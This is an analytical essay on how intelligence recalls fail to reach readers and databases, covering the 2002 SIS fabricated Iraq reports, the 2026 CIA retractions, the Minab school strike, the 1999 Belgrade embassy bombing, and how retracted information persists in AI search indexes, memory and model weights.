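In September 2002 Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) issued two reports that Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents. They came from a new source "on trial". SIS got the material through an intermediary and had never met the Iraqi who supposedly supplied it. A handful of senior officials received the first report on 11 September, and the head of SIS, Sir Richard Dearlove, briefed Tony Blair on it in person the next day. According to the BBC's *Chilcot report*, the official inquiry into the war later found that this personal intervention gave "added weight" to a report that nobody had properly evaluated.

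According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Sir John Chilcot, the source's first report gave officials the assurance to state in the government's public dossier of 24 September 2002 that Iraq had continued to make chemical and biological agents. The inquiry found that doubts about the source had emerged inside SIS by December 2002, and that in mid-February 2003 the service learned he had been lying to it for some time. SIS did not tell Blair's office, and the invasion began in March.

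On 3 April SIS reissued the reports to a wider readership, but not to the senior people who had received the originals. It commented that it had no reason to dismiss most of the material, but acknowledged that the weapon the source described, with its glass spheres of nerve agent, closely resembled a fictional one in the film *The Rock*. A reader had pointed this out when the second report first circulated, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had told the other original readers.

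In June 2003 SIS finally met the supposed supplier of the intelligence, who denied providing any of it. On 3 July an officer wrote that SIS now had to withdraw the reports without spreading scepticism about its other reporting on chemical weapons. SIS issued the notice on 29 July. It described the sourcing chain as discredited but added that this did not necessarily invalidate what the reports said, so a reader could have taken it as either a recall or a caveat.

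SIS sent the notice to most of the original recipients, including the offices of the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, and the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, but not to No. 10 or the office of the chancellor, Gordon Brown. The next day Dearlove sent Blair a letter with the service's annual report, which mentioned no doubts and said he was confident events would prove the pre-war intelligence picture correct.

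Straw learned of the withdrawal in September 2003, when SIS asked his permission to show the reports to a parliamentary committee. Blair and Hoon learned of it through the Butler review of the intelligence, which reported in July 2004, about a year after the notice. Blair's office had never received the notice, and Hoon had not heard about it even though his office had received it.

A senior SIS officer told the inquiry that withdrawal notices are "not the sort of thing ministers get up early to read". He imagined that a colleague had assumed No. 10 would not be interested. This explanation is plausible and probably applies to other services. New intelligence gives a minister something to do or say, whereas a withdrawal takes away something the minister already believed, so a busy official can easily treat it as record-keeping. The head of SIS had presented the original report to Blair in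 person, but nobody did the same with the withdrawal.

SIS was also wrong about where its reports had been used. In April 2003 it told the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's agreed assessments, that nobody had used them for the dossier. In July an SIS officer complained that the committee's staff "continue to claim (wrongly)" that they had been used, but the inquiry found that the staff were right. An originator that believes nobody has relied on its report has little reason to recall it quickly.

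By July 2003 the invasion was over, so the missed notice did not affect the decision to go to war. The silence in February and March was more serious because ministers and their advisers, unaware of the doubts, kept repeating the judgements. The inquiry concluded that Dearlove should have made sure Blair and Straw knew about the doubts.

SIS handled its next withdrawal better. On 2 June 2004 it told the Foreign Office of doubts about the reporting behind the dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. Straw had the papers sent to Blair "without delay", and Blair asked for a damage assessment within days. By 18 June officials had found the sub-source's material in five committee assessments and one update. They concluded that the key judgements would have been the same without it. The service formally withdrew the reporting on 28 September,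 118 days after raising the doubts. Straw told the House of Commons on 12 October, and Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, gave a written statement to the House of Lords. The claim was famous by then and Butler's team was already taking evidence, so everyone involved had a reason to read the notice.

| Reporting | First recorded doubt | Main uses | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exile group's defector | Soon after February 2002 | July and October 2002; 5 February 2003 | Fabrication notice, May 2002; no recall at that time |
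| Curveball | May 2000 | October 2002; 5 February 2003 | US recall, May 2004; British withdrawal, 29 September 2004 |
| SIS reports of September 2002 | By December 2002 | Dossier of 24 September 2002; later assessments; reissue of 3 April 2003 | 29 July 2003 |
| SIS "45 minutes" reporting | By June 2004 | Dossier of 24 September 2002; assessments to February 2003 | 28 September 2004 |

Britain withdrew Curveball's reporting about four months after the Americans did. SIS knew in June 2004 that the CIA had withdrawn some of it, but thought it "premature" to discount everything he had said. A recall by one ally does not bind another, which may have its own reasons to wait. An ally that received a faulty assessment through Maven could likewise keep using it after the United States recalled it.

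### A recall that readers may not trust

In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products from the past decade or so. The CIA (2026) said the products fell short of tradecraft standards (the profession's rules for sourcing and reasoning) and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds, and the CIA agreed after an internal review led by its deputy director. The agency published redacted versions of three, which dealt with women in white extremist movements, LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

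The CIA fully retracted 17 of the 19 reports, according to The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports, including analyses of white nationalism*, which cites The Washington Post. A senior CIA official told reporters that the topics were inappropriate for the agency and that some of the reports relied on biased sources. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending such reports back for years because they contained no intelligence. Lyngaas (2026) points out in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the three published reports came out under three different presidents, including Trump in his first term. That makes it harder to see the move as an attack on a single predecessor.

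Critics saw political interference. Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, argued in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that political appointees should not dictate which analysis is acceptable. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA and counterterrorism executive, read the three reports and found clear judgements, cited reporting and no policy advice. He concluded in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that the agency had not made its case.

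Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, argued that the report on extremist women was right. The report warned in 2021 that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber to 30 years in prison. She had done propaganda and recruitment work for the Terrorgram Collective, a designated terrorist group.

The critics have the stronger case on the three published reports. The CIA's announcement does not identify a false statement or an invented source in any of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 16 are worse. The 2020 memorandum allows a substantive recall over accuracy, the integrity of a source or the soundness of a judgement. Biased sources could qualify, but an unsuitable topic is not one of the grounds.

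A counterterrorism officer who has the 2021 report on file and thinks its recall was political may keep using the report, and she may be right to. The greater danger comes later, when she receives a notice about a real fabricator under the same heading and may not know whether that recall is political too. Nobody appears to have measured whether the 2026 retractions have had this effect, so for now it is only a reasonable fear.

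Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump, regards the retractions as a pretext. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) proposes that Congress require that every recall or substantive revision have a written rationale, that the rationale go to the intelligence committees, and that any dissent be preserved. Notices already have to give a reason, so the proposal would add a reader outside the executive branch and a record of who disagreed, which would help recipients tell a factual error from a political dispute.

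Political conflict can also interrupt delivery. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that lawmakers and their staffs briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from ODNI twice, after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025 and after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Their sources do not mention a missed recall, but a recall sent during such a gap could fail to reach readers who still had the original report, and they would have no reason to suspect they had missed it.

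### Output with no title or recipient list

The 2020 memorandum does not mention AI, but it covers some AI-written intelligence. When an analyst at an intelligence agency drafts a report with a chatbot and issues it, the report has a title, a date and a list of recipients, so the agency can recall it like any other. It is less clear whether the memorandum covers the report on the Chinese ship, because that report came from a special operations command and the memorandum addresses intelligence agencies without mentioning military commands.

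The recall procedure is poorly suited to output that a model produces continuously. A vision model might spend three weeks mistaking a type of farm lorry for a missile launcher and produce 4,000 false detections, none with a title, which may have reached users through several platforms. If each detection counts as a product, the rule of one notice per product requires 4,000 notices, which nobody would read. If not, the agency has nothing to recall, and the duty to trace and warn about derived products may never begin, because it depends on somebody having revised or recalled the original. An agency could reply that the memorandum's stated purpose, to stop the further use of false information, is broad enough to cover detections, but it would still have to invent a procedure for recalling them.

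A useful recall would have to warn people that this version of the model is unreliable on launchers and also mark each of the 4,000 records. A warning alone would repeat the mistake of the 2002 fabrication notice, which left every item from the source unmarked in the files. An analyst would again have to remember the warning and work out whether the detection in front of her came from that version. Software can mark the records quickly, but only if each one shows which version of the model produced it and when.

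Fifty analysts who ask the same chatbot similar questions may receive the same error in fifty different wordings. These answers have no distribution list because nobody disseminated them, though system logs, if they exist, could help reconstruct one. Even logs may not help once somebody pastes an answer into an email. Documents written by people can also be hard to recall. Curlee describes a three-page CIA note, released by the White House in July 2026, that had no date, serial number or authoring office, so a recall notice would have little to refer to.

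It is also unclear who should send the notice. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a conduit for Curveball's reporting, and an office that forwards a model's output can easily take the same view. The developer built the model, another agency may run it, and an analyst accepted the result with a click. Unless one of them is named as the originator, each can reasonably expect another to issue the recall.

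Correcting an entry on a live map updates every screen, but a commander who looked an hour earlier and has since left the room still believes the old version. The 2020 rules require a notice to every recipient when a revision is substantive. To send such notices, the map would need a record of who had viewed the entry and a way to reach them after they had logged off.

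## Corrections that never reach the database used for action

Even when a recall notice reaches every reader of a report, the faulty claim can remain in the database planners use to choose targets. Someone also has to correct that entry, and that person often never saw the notice.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official cited by Michigan Public (2026). Other officials have told reporters that the military's target data still listed the building as part of a naval base. An analyst had noted in 2019 that the building seemed to have become a school.

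People appear to have made the faulty record, so the case is evidence about databases more than about AI-generated intelligence. It is still fairly relevant to AI, because software that proposes targets from a database inherits the database's mistakes. The sourcing is a bigger problem, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and most public knowledge of the error comes from unnamed officials. Many accounts also repeat the same two reports, one from the Los Angeles Times and one from CNN, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

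### A school on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces that has its own navy. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Common Dreams' account of CNN's report of 7 July. The New York Times (2026) also examined the imagery and found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

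According to press reports described in a letter from 25 senators (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), at least one US analyst noticed in 2019 or earlier that the former naval site now looked like a school. The analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that had no link to the authoritative database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

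Those later reviews are the hardest part to explain. The New York Times reported that in March investigators did not fully understand how the outdated data had reached US Central Command. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the commentator dolos offers a possible explanation that is openly a guess. dolos assumes that the whole compound had one identifying number in the database and several aimpoints, the exact spots that weapons should hit, and that one aimpoint was on the building before it became a school. The set would then have stayed in a war plan for years. If that is right, a reviewer who asked whether the base was still a base would have correctly answered yes, because the mistake concerned only one building within it.

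The imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites, which dates it to about 2019. The fence had stood for at least three years by then, so the imagery's age does not fully explain the error either. If the report is accurate, the planners may have had a picture of a school that was labeled as naval, and relied on the label.

The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Its "target coding" marked the school building as a military target when the data passed to Central Command, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times. Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from this outdated information, as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) also reports. So the missile probably hit the building it was aimed at. The images in NPR's *Satellite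 images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) also suggest a precision attack on the neighbouring military complex that included the school.

The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Between 170 and 264 pupils, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, were in the building when three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

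Published death tolls run from 156 to nearly 200. The lowest, from O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), includes 120 children. Just Security gives at least 165 dead. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which matched some names on lists of the dead to details on body bags and caskets. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives "nearly 200" in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), its summary of the CNN report. That figure may be a rounding of 182. The counts of children vary even more than the totals. The senators' letter, for instance, combines the higher total of 175 with the lower figure of about 120 children.

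### MIDB and MARS

DIA oversees the authoritative database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), and its successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. MARS is meant to automate much of that work but is years behind schedule.

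Suppose an analyst looks at new imagery in a separate tool, sees a playground and writes a remark. The remark stays in that tool and can't affect targeting until somebody manually updates the site's entry in MIDB. That person may have no reason to look at the site that day and no way of knowing the remark exists. Meanwhile, the analyst has recorded the finding in an official system and can reasonably believe the job is done. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

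The military had known for years that its records were old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years out of date. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies in the system. When Bloomberg asked DIA about the flaws and the delay to MARS, a spokesperson spoke generally about its analysts' thorough work.

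It is reasonable to restrict changes to such a database, because if every tool could rewrite it, errors would get in as easily as corrections. A vision model that mistook a school for a barracks could make the school a target. That risk is a reason to have a person approve each change, but that person still needs to know when an analyst has proposed one.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Three sources told CNN that before the war, senior military officials received messages warning that the intelligence behind many Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. Xinhua reports that both MIDB and MARS carried them. This suggests that moving to MARS, the newer system, would not have been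 enough, because it also held entries that nobody had refreshed.

Senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources attribute this to "expediency" and say that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. As the war approached and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had too little time to update the information on every target, so they began with the "high-level" ones that seemed to pose the most immediate threat, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many "low-level" targets went onto the strike list with old information, some of it from a decade earlier.

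That order of work is easy to defend because a launcher can move within the hour, which makes its old coordinates useless, but it can leave a fixed target unchecked for years if nobody considers it urgent. In that time, a building's use can change even though its coordinates remain accurate. The senators were also not persuaded by haste as an excuse, since the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

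The staleness warnings appeared in the right system but did not mention children. A commander who is told that hundreds of records are old still does not know which site is now a school, and most of the sites will not have changed. The 2019 remark was specific, but it was in a tool that targeting staff did not draw on. A commander who had seen both would have had a much stronger reason to stop, but no official is reported to have seen both.

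Target vetting, the optional check on the intelligence about a target, is meant to provide what was requested in the warnings. US doctrine separates vetting from validation, which checks whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. Validation depends on the facts that vetting is supposed to establish. A military lawyer who reads in the file that a building belongs to a naval base will find nothing there to contradict it, and will probably approve the building as a target.

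Optional vetting makes sense for a launcher that will be gone in an hour, but much less sense for a building that has been in the files for over a decade. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Central Command did review its targets before operations against Iran.

The public accounts leave several points open:

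- whether the entry for the school carried its own warning or fell under a general one;
- which commanders approved the target, and what they had read about it;
- whether anyone vetted it;
- whether the analyst who wrote the 2019 remark also told a colleague who could change MIDB.

The answers help determine who was at fault and what to repair. If the school's own entry carried a warning, the main failure was in command. If it did not, the database gave commanders less reason to look at that building than the press reports imply.

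### The dispute over AI's part

Many people immediately blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how much the military had relied on it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this early speculation was wrong. dolos also thinks the military made the mistake "the old-fashioned way", without help from AI.

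They are right that AI did not create the false record. The fence was up by 2016, and the analyst wrote the remark in 2019, years before Maven used a language model.

It is less clear what AI did with the record in 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The school may have been among them, or, as dolos supposes, planners may have taken it from an old war plan. Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

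Others argue that AI did its damage through speed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days, and the mechanisms for human review were underfunded. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer sees the strike as an example of a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

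This argument is plausible but hard to prove. CNN's sources attribute the pressure to leaders who wanted targets quickly, and such leaders would have rushed analysts in any war. But they could hardly have asked for so many targets unless they expected software to help handle them, and the number of analysts who could update old records did not grow to match. Nobody has published the figures that would settle the question, such as how long a reviewer spent on the Minab entry or how many entries each reviewer had to review.

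A more hopeful view is that AI could have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to check. This is plausible because the school had a website and a painted sports field, which a fairly simple program might have found.

But a person had already found the change in 2019. A source also told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked it up, though this may refer to the same remark. Better detection would have given the military another correct observation that also had no route into MIDB. AI would have helped only if its findings went to somebody with the authority and time to change the record.

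### After the strike

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026), and another source told CNN that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". By 4 March, four days after the strike, NPR had reported, based on commercial satellite images, that outdated targeting information might be to blame. But if the analyst's remark counts as the first sign of an error, the correction took about seven years and came only after the strike had killed the children.

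President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran for the strike. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces that claim to an early US assessment that the missile was Iranian, which intelligence officials dismissed almost immediately. The president had thus used a discarded assessment to explain a strike that was itself based on outdated intelligence. According to KTNV, he later said he was not certain who was responsible, and then that he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation. Reuters noticed that a map the Pentagon had shown reporters on 4 March marked a strike where Minab lies.

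Damage reviews normally have three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether a weapon hit its intended target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, review all relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility, but the third had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources call that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

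A US official told Cohen that the incident needed a thorough investigation by somebody independent of Central Command and every agency involved in the strike, and that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The argument has some merit, because DIA had supplied the faulty target coding and would have been reviewing its own work. Another source replied that the investigation and the third-stage review could have gone ahead at the same time. The sources also suspect a political motive, because a third-stage review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted the president a year earlier and DIA's director had later lost his job.

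Even if the official is right about independence, the two reviews serve different purposes. An investigation of fault can take months and stay secret until it is finished. Commanders who were still choosing targets needed to know much sooner whether other entries in the same databases had the same defect. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, although it could have helped commanders avoid mistakes in the strikes they were still launching. Correcting the school's own entry after the strike was easy, but it would have been more useful to correct the entries for similar sites that had not yet been hit. No public account shows whether anyone did.

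Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get those features.

The independent investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The official who defended the delay to Cohen said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which needed further examination. That fits the known history of the record, but it does not explain why Congress could not see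 the existing findings.

In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The 25 senators who wrote in July asked for the full report by the 20th, along with an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a repeat. Trump told Fox News that month that old intelligence might have been the cause. But he doubted that a conclusive report was possible, and he suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

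In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On 26 November, 271 days after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Outdated databases had contributed to an earlier American strike. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. The CIA had nominated the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July.

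The CIA had the right street address for the arms agency, but its maps did not show the building. An officer estimated the position from the numbering on nearby streets, a method that may help a soldier navigate but is far too rough for aiming a bomb. The estimated position was the embassy's, about 300 metres from the agency's headquarters.

Reviewers then checked the site against military and intelligence databases, including those that listed buildings NATO should not hit. The embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases had its new location. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody involved in the targeting asked them. The reviews looked like several separate checks, but they all relied on databases with the same gap, much as circular reporting makes one source look like several. The databases omitted a protected building in Belgrade and still listed a building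 in Minab as military after it had become a school, so a planner who trusted them would have seen no obstacle in either case.

One intelligence officer suspected that the Belgrade target was not the arms agency's headquarters, though he did not know it was an embassy. He told working-level colleagues about his doubts in the days before the strike. On 7 May he learned that the target was on that night's list and tried again, but the bomber was already on its way from Missouri. His concern did not reach anyone who would call off the attack. It was also easy to underrate, because colleagues might have thought the mistake would only waste bombs on the wrong office building.

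The United States acknowledged that mistake within about a day, and Tenet explained it publicly 76 days after the bombing. China did not accept the explanation. In October 1999 The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, which US officials denied. Tenet's account also deserves some caution because his agency had nominated the target. But outsiders could test it, and in it he admitted that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. Shanahan described a similar shortage to the Los Angeles Times in 2026. He said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

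## Retracted information that survives inside AI systems

An AI system can keep using a report after the originator has recalled it and someone has corrected the authoritative database. The system may have copied the text into a search index or its own notes, or written new conclusions based on it, and changing the original does not automatically change those copies or conclusions. Somebody has to find everything that relies on the report and work out how much of it is still justified.

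No published experiment appears to have used real intelligence reports to test whether retracted information survives inside AI systems. The closest evidence comes from tests in which language models answer questions about retracted scientific papers, solve small logic problems or track facts about imaginary users. Scientific retractions are in one way easier to handle, because they are public and a model with internet access can look them up. Armed forces have a different advantage, because they can change their own indexes.

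### Where a withdrawn report can persist

Suppose an analyst uploads a report to her command's chatbot. The software splits the report into passages and files them in a search index, where the chatbot can look them up to answer questions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A colleague asks for a summary, and the system caches the summary (saves a copy) to avoid repeating the work. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, reads the summary and stores one of its facts in memory. The agent's conclusion goes into a briefing. Months later, a developer trains a new model on the command's files, and the report influences the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers.

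Then the originator recalls the report, and an administrator deletes the file.

| Where the report persists | What deleting the file changes | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Often nothing until the software rebuilds the index | Remove or block the passages |
| Cached summary | Nothing, because the summary is a separate text | Discard it and summarise the remaining sources |
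| Agent's memory | Nothing | Find the entry and mark it as withdrawn |
| Conclusions already drawn | Nothing, though checking them becomes harder | Test each one against the support it has left |
| Model weights | Nothing in a model that has already learned from it; future models can avoid it | Retrain or edit the model, or give it the correction whenever it answers |

Deleting a recalled report can make things worse, because someone who later finds its claim in a briefing can no longer open the report and see that the originator recalled it. An inquiry may also need the report to establish what a commander had been told on a particular day. It is usually better to keep the report, mark it as recalled and stop software from using it as current evidence, unless the law requires its removal, as it can after a surveillance violation.

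### Retracted papers in training data and answers

Errors are hardest to correct in a model's weights, and the training data often lacks the correction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that about a third of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 were in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models. In a sample of 145 of those papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction in the collection. A model trained only on that collection would learn from those 115 papers without encountering their retractions.

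Models are also poor at recognising retracted work unaided. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Each model wrongly answered "no" for between 82% and 88% of the articles. The models often gave false reasons even when they answered correctly. The opposite error was rare. A test on the full text of 34,070 sound articles produced 55 false claims of retraction.

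Analysts seldom ask whether a report has been recalled if they have no reason to doubt it. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes an earlier study that is closer to that situation. Researchers asked ChatGPT to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. ChatGPT did not mention a retraction or a relevant error in any of its 6,510 answers, and it gave 190 of the papers relatively high scores.

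Other tests give very different rates. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a smaller test, in which GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The studies covered different fields and probably asked different kinds of questions, so neither rate is a good guide to how often an intelligence chatbot would repeat a recalled report. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one should do much better if it checks a list of retractions before answering, but someone would have to provide that list on a classified network.

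*Dead Science Walking* proposes a simple score for measuring the problem:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{U}{\max(1, N)}$$

Here *N* is the number of citations that support a claim, and *U* is the number of those citations that refer to retracted works without a warning. An answer with ten supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 0.8. An intelligence agency could calculate the same score from its recall notices. But the score covers only what a model cites, so an answer that repeats a retracted claim and cites nothing scores a perfect 1.

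Researchers have tried to correct models by editing their weights directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes a single fact in a model, such as the city where a landmark stands, by adjusting one of its layers. The following year Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested such methods with MQuAKE, a set of questions whose answers depend on an edited fact. The edited models often repeated the new fact but gave wrong answers to questions that depended on it. For example, a model might name the new British prime minister but still name the old one's spouse when asked who was married to the prime minister.

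*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently repeating an outdated scientific claim. In intelligence work, retracted information is probably less of a worry in a model's weights than in the index and the agent's memory, because a chatbot can read this morning's report through its index without being trained on it.

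### How truth maintenance works

Computer scientists studied how to withdraw conclusions long before language models existed. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each conclusion with the reasons for it. When a premise fails, the program traces what depends on it and withdraws every conclusion that has no valid support left. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version also records which sets of assumptions would support each conclusion. An analyst could use it to check which conclusions would survive if a particular source turned out to be lying, before anyone recalls that source's reports.

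A small invented example shows how this works. Report R says that a warehouse holds missile parts and that they came by sea. Report S, from another agency, also says that the warehouse holds missile parts but does not mention how they arrived. Analysts write two assessments and a briefing:

- **Assessment A:** the warehouse holds missile parts. R or S would be enough to support this.
- **Assessment B:** the parts came by sea. Only R supports this.
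- **Briefing C:** the navy should inspect ships on that route. This rests on B.

Then the originator withdraws R.

| Item | If S is independent | If S was copied from R |
|---|---|---|
| Report S | Stands | Falls |
| Assessment A | Stands, with less support | Falls |
| Assessment B | Falls | Falls |
| Briefing C | Falls | Falls |

An item that has lost its support may still be true. The parts may have come by sea, even though the analysts no longer have a reason to say so. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) likewise distinguishes withdrawing a statement from asserting its opposite.

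The result also depends on how the sources combine to support the conclusion. If R had identified the warehouse and S had described what was inside, A would have needed both reports, and retracting R would have left A unsupported even though S was sound. A list of sources at the end of a document does not show whether the conclusion needs all of them or any one of them.

A system that only marks conclusions as in or out also misses changes in confidence. Suppose the analysts began with a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the warehouse held missile parts, and each independent report multiplies the odds by four. R raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, and S raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If R is withdrawn and S is independent, the analysts should return to 50%. If S was copied from R, the two should have counted as one report, so the analysts should never have gone above 50% and should now return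 to 20%.

### Circular reporting and machine rewording

When S is copied from R, the result is circular reporting. A truth maintenance system can handle this correctly, but only if someone has recorded that S came from R. Without that link, the program withdraws R but keeps S, and leaves A at 50% when it should be at 20%. A may even look more reliable, because it seems to have survived a check.

Something similar could have happened in Birmingham, where a newcomer would have found several police documents that mentioned the same nonexistent football match, all based on one answer from the chatbot Copilot.

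People who copy text often leave traces, such as an odd phrase or a misspelled name, that a reader or a simple program can match to the original. A language model can remove all of these in one pass. It may reorder the facts, translate them, merge them with another report and drop the serial number, so that the copy shares no sentence with the original.

Software can look for similar meanings instead of similar words, but a match does not show that one report came from the other, because two honest witnesses to the same delivery would also produce reports with similar meanings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, included this difficulty in their test of agent memory by adding entries that resemble an outdated one but do not depend on it. A system that withdrew everything similar would discard good evidence. Similarity is a good reason to check where a report came from, but that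 check requires a record of what the author, or the model, had read.

AI systems can also create circular support by themselves. Suppose a model summarises R and files the summary in its index. It then writes assessment A from the summary and later updates the summary using A. After R is gone, A and the summary support only each other. Doyle's system guarded against such loops by requiring every chain of support to start outside the loop, but an ordinary search index has no such rule.

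### Asking a model to reconsider

A language model could try to do the rechecking itself by reading the recall notice and working out what is still valid. Park and colleagues tested this skill on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their simplest task was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had both priority and the highest score, so the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again.

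B was still the right answer, but the models gave it only 46.7% of the time on average. When the withdrawal meant that the answer should change, they were right 93.1% of the time. In the warehouse example, the first kind of error would be like dropping assessment A along with R even though an independent report still supports A. That can be as dangerous as keeping a false report, since A might be a correct warning of an attack.

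Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Some of this reasoning suggests that the models may have failed because they seem to have stopped considering the candidate once it lost priority. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped less. In a smaller group of five models that answered directly, this instruction added an average of 3.2 percentage points across four tasks, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate. Training on a particular task helped much more, but the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks.

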